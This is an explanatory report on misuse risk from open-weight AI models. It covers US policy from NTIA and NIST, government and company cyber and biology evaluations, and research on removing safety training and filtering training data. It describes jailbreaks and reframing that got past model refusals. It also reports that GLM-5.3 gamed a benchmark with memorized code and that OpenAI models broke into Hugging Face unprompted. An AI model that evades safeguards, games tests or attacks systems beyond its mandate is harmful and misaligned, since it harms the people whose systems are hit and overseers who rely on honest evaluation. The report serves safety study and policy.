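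It gave several reasons for doubting that much would change. Attackers could already download capable tools for free, such as Metasploit, a widely used program for testing whether systems can be broken into. Cheap tools had been spreading to less skilled attackers for years, so open models might continue that trend. Some hackers might not bother to change methods that already worked. Defenders also benefit from open models.

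The argument about free tools has weakened the most over time. Metasploit mostly runs attacks that somebody has already worked out, so a model that can find an unknown flaw and write the attack itself does something different. If someone repeated NTIA's measurement with such a model, they would find a higher marginal risk.

### Why NTIA chose to watch and wait

NTIA considered three policies: restricting weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness.

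The government could have restricted open weights by banning the publication of certain weights, controlling their export, licensing the firms allowed to have them, or requiring developers to widen access in stages. The main argument in favour was that restrictions could keep dangerous models, especially those trained on biological data, away from attackers and foreign rivals. NTIA weighed this against the damage to research and transparency and the chance that talent and investment would move abroad. Some commenters also argued that publishing weights is speech protected by the First Amendment, as some courts have found for open-source software.

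A hands-off policy would have put the least burden on developers, and the government could have gone further by promoting openness through subsidies or its own purchasing. But under this policy the government would have known less about emerging dangers and had fewer ways to respond. Monitoring would cost money and could burden small companies, but it would keep the other two policies available. NTIA recommended monitoring and advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time. It added that the evidence did not rule out future restrictions.

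The plan had three steps. The government would first collect evidence by encouraging audits, or requiring them where the law allowed, and by funding research. It would keep a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones, and give each risk a set of possible responses and one or more warning signs, each with a threshold. Officials would then compare the evidence with the thresholds. They would consider acting only when a warning sign had crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. They might keep a model's weights private while allowing a hosted service, or take a measure unrelated to weights if that would prevent the harm more effectively.

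NTIA acknowledged that the plan had a timing problem. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the dangerous weights had been released, when a restriction could no longer help.

NTIA proposed using closed models as an early warning, because the strongest ones usually gain an ability months or years before open models match it. The agency called this interval the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to measure it. Officials could test a closed model, find a dangerous ability, and decide what to do before any open model had it.

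This is a good idea, but it only works while closed models are ahead of open-weight ones by more time than the government needs to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the lead is less than a year, which leaves little time to run tests, agree on what the results mean and pass a law. NTIA also admitted in 2024 that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

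### What survived the order

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, six months after NTIA published its advice. The government has since built some of what NTIA described, though under different policies.

The testing in NTIA's plan now exists, and the thresholds exist in part. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body within NIST, has evaluated open-weight models, including Chinese ones. The executive order of June 2026 sets a level of cyber capability at which a model qualifies for government review, but that level doesn't cover chemistry or biology. The review is also voluntary, so reaching the level does not oblige a developer to keep its weights private. Under NTIA's plan, crossing a threshold could have led to that obligation.

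NTIA's own part has changed most, since its role under the AI Action Plan is to promote open models.

### NIST's advice to developers

While NTIA was advising the president, NIST was writing voluntary guidelines for the companies that build the models. Its US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later turned into CAISI, published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in 2024 and a much longer second draft six months later, in 2025. People usually call both drafts NIST AI 800-1.

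The drafts share seven objectives for developers. Before training, a developer works out who might misuse the model and how, and plans safeguards against that misuse. It protects the weights from theft if it plans to keep them secret. It measures what the finished model can do, puts safeguards in place before release, and watches for misuse afterwards. It publishes an account of how it handled the risk.

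The tests that NIST recommends before release suit open models well. NIST says developers should get the best performance they can from a model on dangerous tasks, including by fine-tuning it, because an attacker might do the same. It also says testers acting as attackers should consider every level of access, up to having the weights, and testing the model with its safeguards removed, which is close to how an attacker would normally use an open model.

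Test results also need a margin of safety, because people will keep finding new ways to improve a model and get around its safeguards after its release. NIST suggests a wider margin when the possible harm is more severe or less certain. A developer of open weights has particular reason to leave a wide margin, since it cannot correct an underestimate later. NIST also suggests offering a model through an API first, to learn about its effects before making the weights public.

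### How NIST measures the added risk

NIST limits the second draft of its guidelines to "additional or novel misuse risk" and tells developers to compare a model with the tools attackers already have. For this it cites Kapoor and colleagues, as well as a RAND study of biological attacks.

The appendix on cyber misuse turns the comparison into arithmetic. A developer begins with the harm that some type of attack does now, such as its yearly cost, and estimates how far the model would increase it. NIST describes three ways in which that can happen:

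- *Automation* lets each attacker attempt more attacks.
- *Attainment* makes each attempt more likely to succeed.
- *Accessibility* lets more people attempt attacks at all.

NIST gives the example of a model that automates a task taking up 20% of the time an attack requires. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can carry out 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many in the same time. If harm rises in proportion to the number of attacks, total harm is 1.25 times the baseline, and the marginal risk is the increase of 0.25 times the baseline.

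NIST warns that the real relationship is unlikely to be this simple. The increase would be smaller if the extra targets are harder to break into than the earlier ones, and larger if cheaper attacks attract new attackers. For rare disasters, NIST suggests multiplying the damage by the increase in its likelihood.

The moving baseline is a problem here too, because the increases compound. For example, if five successive models each allowed 25% more attacks than the last, each developer would report a 25% increase, but the number of attacks would grow to about three times the original (1.25⁵). NIST tells developers to update their estimates as conditions change and to compare old predictions with what happened, but its practice on risk assessment has no step for adding up the increases from a series of releases.

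For chemical and biological misuse, NIST considers how severe the harm would be, how likely the model is to help someone overcome a particular obstacle, and how much that help would add to what the person can already do. The added help varies greatly between attackers. A professional laboratory that can already make a known pathogen gains little, while an untrained person may gain more. A single figure for a model's marginal risk would hide this variation, so NIST has developers assess separate profiles, such as a lone amateur, a trained scientist or an organised violent group.

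NIST also describes a cheaper method. If a widely used model has already been through laboratory studies, the developer of a weaker model can compare the two models' scores and conclude that its own is no more dangerous. This helps small open-weight developers, who could rarely afford laboratory studies. The method is sound when the new model really is weaker. If each new model is slightly stronger than the last, the comparison becomes weaker evidence of safety, because the laboratory studies tested a model from several releases earlier. The EU's Code of Practice also lets providers compare their models with existing ones.

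### What changed between the drafts

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists among its main changes a stronger emphasis on marginal risk and revisions to make the guidelines proportionate and useful for developers of open models. More than 70 experts commented on the first draft. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, sent a detailed response and later reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

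| Subject | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | Compare the model with an attacker's other tools when estimating its impact | Apply the guidelines to added risk only, measured against a baseline |
| Deciding on release | Release only if the risk is within the organisation's own limits; otherwise modify, delay or cancel | Match the release to the remaining risk; if safeguards cannot manage it, consider modifying or delaying |
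| Publishing weights | Consider when this is appropriate | Consider offering an API first |
| Misuse of published weights | Consider other ways to monitor for malicious behaviour | Keep a channel for reports, and work with hosting sites on versions meant for misuse |
| If no safeguard is good enough | Change the development plan, or do not develop the model | Change the plan, and delay development if necessary |

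The second draft is more practical for open-weight developers, who can at least receive reports and ask a hosting site to take down a version that somebody has built for attacks. It is also milder. In the first draft, NIST wanted each developer to define an unacceptable level of risk for every type of misuse, and named cancelling a release as one possible outcome. The matching parts of the second draft omit both points and instead have developers consider their "risk tolerances" and modify or delay a release.

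NIST did not settle how its advice on dangerous biology applies to open weights. It suggests restricting access to each ability according to how dangerous it is. Help with laboratory work or with making a biological agent has serious legitimate uses as well as serious potential for harm, so a developer might check that users belong to a recognised institution and monitor them closely. The developer might highly restrict access to help with spreading an agent as a weapon. These controls do not work on a downloaded model. This suggests that a developer should remove such abilities before publishing the weights or keep the model closed, though NIST does not say so. NIST warns that filtering the training data may fail, because a model can infer some of the missing biology from related material.

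Neither version of the guidelines was binding. NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order that had asked for it and supplied its definition of a dual-use model. The draft also rests on the National AI Initiative Act, which the revocation did not affect. NIST accepted comments until 15 March 2025. The clearest later information on the draft's status comes from a weak source, a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) on an AI auditing company's website. According to the update, the draft was still an active initiative in August 2025.

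## What have tests shown about open-weight models and cyber, biological or chemical harm?

The best open-weight models can now carry out some cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. In most tests they are about four to seven months behind the best closed models. The evidence on biology is less direct. Open models answer difficult laboratory questions well and refuse fewer dangerous ones than American closed models do, but a person who gets a good answer still has to make it work in a laboratory. There is even less public evidence on chemical weapons.

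### How far open models lag in hacking

In its July 2026 study, AISI measured the lag by finding which older closed models each open model could match. It gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography. It graded the tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 were for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

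Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The testers also used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading cyber model even at its release.

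AISI based its estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag on these results. Its earlier internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The gap has probably narrowed, but the exact amount is unclear because the two ranges overlap slightly and the newer one is based on two models.

Open models were cheaper on both the simulated network and short tasks. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at the simulated network that used all 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt, although this only helps on attacks that V4-Pro sometimes completes. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

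AISI's simulated networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones because they have no security staff defending them and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI has fewer of these networks than short tasks, so it treats the network results as weaker evidence. When a model stalled, the testers could not tell whether it lacked a hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. They made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and they thought this led them to slightly underestimate what those models can do. They also warned against applying the results beyond cyber capabilities.

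A lag in months doesn't show how much weaker the open models are. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from just before those jumps, so it could be far less capable than the best closed models even if it is only a few months behind them.

### Writing exploits

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the size of that difference. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It compared GLM-5.2 with closed models running without their system-level safeguards, so that filters would not hide their capabilities.

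CAISI's main cyber test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, then tries to write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to make a program do something its makers did not intend. The test has 16 milestones, ranging from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses, and CAISI reports the percentage of available milestones that a model reached. A second benchmark, CTF-Archive, has 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

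| Model | Weights | ExploitBench (%) | CTF-Archive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | No score | 32 (estimate) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2 | 65.6 |

CAISI combined these scores with results from older benchmarks. Its statistical model gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

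*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

CAISI then scales its ability scores so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If a model has an even chance of completing a task, a model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance. GLM-5.2 scored close to Opus 4.6 on this scale, which agrees with AISI's result on short tasks.

UK AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models were able to run any code they chose on about 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not do so on any. GLM-5.2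 scored a few points higher than in CAISI's own report, so small differences between reports may come from how testers set up the benchmark.

In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. A model that stops at step 17 may therefore have done much less than half the work.

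Still, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The best closed models did so six or seven times. For an attacker who can keep trying, the average matters less than whether the model ever succeeds. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

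The Decoder suggests a possible reason why Kimi K3 was worse at exploits than at other work. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have included few examples of advanced hacking. If this explanation is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of hacking skills to open ones. But it is a conjecture, and another Chinese developer soon found a way to close much of the gap.

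### GLM-5.3 and real software

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026. The company says in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from further training, during which its cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The model's ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4, according to Z.ai's own figures, reported by Cornelißen (2026) in *GLM-5.3*. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to write exploits had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

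Anthropic's security researchers reached a similar conclusion in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in this comparison GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview did so in 56. That difference could be due to chance. On a harder test with 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none.

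Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of Z.ai's models, but outside testers also found a large improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking ability, tested GLM-5.2 on attacks with many dependent stages. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the model had the technical skill for individual stages but never completed a whole attack. This suggests that poor long-term planning, rather than a lack of hacking skill, may explain why GLM-5.2 also stalled in AISI's simulated network. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once.

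Tests that use planted flaws can overstate a model's ability to discover real ones, even if the testers cut off its internet access. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts it reviewed, the model had drawn on code memorized from training. A model that has memorized the original program can detect what the testers changed. This would not help much with a real unknown flaw, which is usually in the original program too.

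Some of the most realistic evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox browser during the patch gap, the time between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. A published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs.

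GLM-5.3 produced working attacks against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A person only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The attacks on the newest versions also relied on a flaw that nobody had published. The researchers reported it to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

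The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, and the $1,000 leaves most of that out. They spent a similar amount on Chrome without a successful attack. They don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. The experiment took place offline, so it can't show how many real users an attacker could have lured to the page or how quickly somebody would have noticed.

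Closed models remained ahead even after this improvement. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's combined index of cyber tests. In December 2026, AISI reported that two closed OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no attack path planted by its designers (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). If open models stayed four to seven months behind, one would do the same by about the middle of 2027. This is an extrapolation, and AISI has warned that past lags do not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps.

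### Why refusal tests give different answers

CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards). But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench.

SaferAI, a safety organisation, also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the test on it. Among other open models, Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the joint institutes' attacks, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks.

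The way CAISI presented the work probably explains its two results. Defenders write exploits too, so a model trained to refuse only openly malicious requests will help write them if nobody mentions a crime. Ament and colleagues described their Firefox attacks to GLM-5.3 as a security exercise, and no company hosting the model, including Z.ai, refused them. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques that did not work on Claude. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls.

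In biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones, and in greater detail. SaferAI found no refusals on its biology tasks, which covered work with both legitimate and harmful uses. CAISI graded whether GLM-5.2 complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. A wrong answer, which would not help anyone make a weapon, therefore counted the same as an equally detailed correct one.

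A refusal test of an open model mostly shows how easily someone can misuse it without changing it, whereas every user of a closed model has to get past the refusals being tested. CAISI didn't test any version of GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on the ease of misuse. This omission matters little for exploit writing, which GLM-5.2 didn't refuse anyway, but it matters more in biology, where the refusals kept some of the model's knowledge out of its answers.

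### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out what an attacker could do with the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a similar model from scratch.

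The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero without making it worse at difficult science questions. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and solve specialist problems, such as finding deliberate errors in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles in which a player breaks into a program to find hidden text.

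The biology training raised the model's scores considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. On a test of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the original model scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned model outscored human experts, who scored about 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

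OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. A model at the "High" level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit, helped run four more tests, including one on solving problems in virology experiments. On average, gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

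The extra training made little difference to hacking performance. Every model failed all the simulated network attacks unless the testers gave hints, and gpt-oss often failed for general reasons, such as mismanaging its time or abandoning a promising approach. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either area, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

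This test suits an open-weight release better than a refusal test does, because it assumes an attacker will remove the safeguards. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated what those models could do.

Wallace and colleagues' conclusion about what an attacker could achieve is less secure. They used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and acknowledged that other methods might draw more capability from the model. Their hacking result in particular should not be applied to newer models. GLM-5.3 shows that further training on an existing base can more than double a model's exploit scores, although few attackers could match the training done by a major developer like Z.ai. Wallace and colleagues also recommended assessing absolute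 as well as marginal risk, so that developers do not overlook small increases that add up.

### From a good answer to a working experiment

High scores on biology questions are no longer unusual for AI models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes separate biology and chemistry tests, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. Experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models overtook the biology experts in 2024, and by 2025 they scored up to 60% higher. They were also up to 90% better than experts at suggesting how to fix problems in laboratory experiments.

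These tests measure knowledge that a person could use, but they do not test whether people can use it. Someone without training may ask the wrong question, fail to recognise a bad answer, or lack the practical skill to follow a good one.

AISI came closer to measuring uplift by asking people without a scientific background to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Those using leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure compared with those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

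Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds doesn't mean 4.7 times the chance of success. The result would imply that about 34% of the AI group succeeded if 10% of the internet group had, or about 76% if 40% of the internet group had. Either would be a large improvement, and it is hard to explain by familiarity with test questions, because the participants were people rather than models.

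But the participants wrote procedures and did not carry them out. AISI graded the procedures on a ten-point scale, where a score below five meant something essential was missing. To check the scale, it had some procedures tested in a laboratory. The tests showed that a procedure with a good score could work, but not that the novices could have carried it out themselves.

To test whether a model helps novices succeed in the laboratory, researchers would have to give them equipment and safe materials, let only some of them use the model, and compare how many in each group completed the experiment. AISI says it also studies how using models affects people's success at practical laboratory tasks, and hopes to publish more of that work. Even such a trial would not test whether an attacker could obtain dangerous materials, avoid detection and use the result to cause harm.

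Applying the writing trial to open models requires a further inference. Citing external data, AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months in general ability. On that estimate, the open models of late 2026 are probably at least as capable overall as the models available to AISI's participants. They may therefore give novices similar help with writing a procedure, although general ability is only a rough guide to biological ability.

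### Chemical weapons

Very little of this testing concerns chemical weapons. AISI's study of the lag covered only hacking, and CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 covered hacking and biology. OpenAI treats chemical and biological risk as one category, so its conclusion about gpt-oss formally applies to both. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on some chemistry questions, but their tests of dangerous weapons-related capabilities were all in biology.

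General science scores are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone cause biological or chemical harm. CAISI tested the open-weight GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On a harder science test, they scored 74.5% and 83.0%, respectively. Both gaps are much smaller than the gap in exploit writing, so GLM-5.2 is probably almost as good at textbook chemistry. But these questions do not measure whether a model could help someone obtain restricted ingredients, handle them safely or produce a working weapon.

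Biology results are also a poor substitute for chemistry results. A chemical agent can't multiply after release as a living pathogen can, so a chemical attacker has to produce and deliver the whole quantity needed. Help with theory may therefore be less useful to a chemical attacker whose main difficulty is production. However, the ingredients for a chemical attack may be easier to get.

### Misuse outside the tests

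Incident reports show what people have done with a model, which tests of its abilities cannot. Such reports are hard to produce for open models because the developers cannot see how people use the models. Wallace and colleagues cite OpenAI's reports on misuse of its own services when they mention criminals using language models to write phishing messages and exploits.

Investigators can sometimes recover the malicious code or messages from an attack, but they may not be able to tell from these which model helped write them. The public record would therefore contain more cases involving closed models even if attackers used open-weight and closed models equally often.

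In July 2026, OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face, which used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web. No person had told the models to attack Hugging Face, so this report does not count the incident as misuse. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

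The Firefox experiment supports part of each argument. Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw after the researchers reported it, which should make similar attacks harder. But GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to turn a published fix into an attack, while Firefox and Chrome release updates once a week. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep security fixes private until they are ready to send them to users. A browser company can do that for its own product, but a hospital with older equipment still has to wait for its suppliers and then install the update.

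## Can safeguards survive once anyone can change the weights?

Someone who has a model's weights can remove its trained refusals. Keeping dangerous biology out of the training data is harder to undo, because an attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which takes much more work than getting it to share what it already knows. But enough retraining can defeat any safeguard built into the weights, and the best methods work much better against biological misuse than against hacking. A developer's most dependable protection is therefore its choice of which version of a model to publish and when.

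### Why refusals are easy to remove

Safety training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities. Someone with the weights can remove the wrapper and recover the abilities underneath.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested how common this weakness is in 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion parameters. It applied nine kinds of modification to each model and tried 40 settings for every combination of model and modification. It counted only modifications that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth, because a badly damaged model may comply with every request and still be useless to an attacker.

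For each of the 21 models, at least one modification raised the score for harmful answers above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while leaving most of the model's ability intact. The models included five versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The scale measures whether an answer is compliant, specific and convincing, so a high score doesn't prove that the answer would work.

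### Hardening a finished model

Researchers have tried two main ways to protect a model that has already learned something dangerous. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that such fine-tuning achieves little. In unlearning, the developer tries to remove the dangerous knowledge. One unlearning method, RMU, pushes the model's internal signals for dangerous text towards random noise while keeping its signals for other text stable. Circuit breaking similarly diverts the signals that harmful material produces.

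Researchers often measure resistance by how many fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and its weights change slightly. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that their method, TAR, could withstand hundreds of steps. But other researchers have since found that TAR struggles against fine-tuning and makes models less fluent, which is partly why O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their own comparison. TAR was also one of the five hardened versions that failed in TamperBench.

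Casper and colleagues, whose co-authors include several researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that across the field, the inventors of a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. One likely reason is that inventors train a model against a narrow set of attacks, while outsiders can try others. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* warns that even a few dozen examples can undo current methods within minutes.

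### Keeping the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, tried to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. They filtered the training data in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which cleared more than 90% of the documents cheaply.
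2. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and judged whether each was really about the dangerous subject.

The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8% to 9% of the total. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text.

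They measured the result with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on the standard version of this test by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall measurably.

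The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge of these threats, but it quickly weakened circuit breaking. Many users fine-tune models for innocent reasons and could weaken their safeguards without intending to.

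However, filtering has a serious gap, because a model that knows nothing about a subject can still use a document it is given. When the researchers supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the same kind of question. Adding circuit breaking closed this gap until the researchers also fine-tuned the model, and no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right document could also read it without a model, which limits the uplift. This is less reassuring if the attacker is a novice who can find the document but not understand it.

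The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. It did not help, and further training on it often raised the filtered models' scores.

### Is 10,000 steps enough?

The computing power needed for 10,000 steps is a small obstacle. Each attack in the study took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more.

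O'Brien and colleagues expect the shortage of good training material to be a bigger obstacle. The documents and test questions they used had cost their creators more than $200,000 and covered only fairly harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge. Material on real weapons would be harder to assemble and require rarer expertise. This is the best argument for filtering, but it is untested. Nobody knows how much such material an attacker would need or how good it would have to be. The shortage also protects the public only until someone shares the material or a model already trained on it.

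The experiment has other limits. Its models were weak for their size and had not been trained as chat assistants, and multiple-choice questions are a poor measure of whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

### Stronger methods since

Two later studies got better results from intervening during training. Both used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and both checked whether the intervention damaged the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related field.

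In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data rather than whole documents. A history article with one paragraph on vaccines would lose only the medical passages. A model trained on unfiltered text could match their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text with about one 7,000th of the computing power, compared with about one 30th to match a model trained with document filtering. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

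The 7,000-fold figure measures the gap in the model's medical knowledge at the end of training, and fine-tuning closed that gap with far less additional training than the figure suggests. Undoing token filtering took 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much. Rathi and Radford also answered the common objection that a model must understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one. It seems to have learned to recognise subjects that were largely missing from its training data.

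Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and then used some of them to push the model away from the subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step in the opposite direction. In simplified form:

*ordinary step: new weights = old weights − η × ∇L(kept text)*

*suppression step: new weights = old weights + c × η × ∇L(removed text)*

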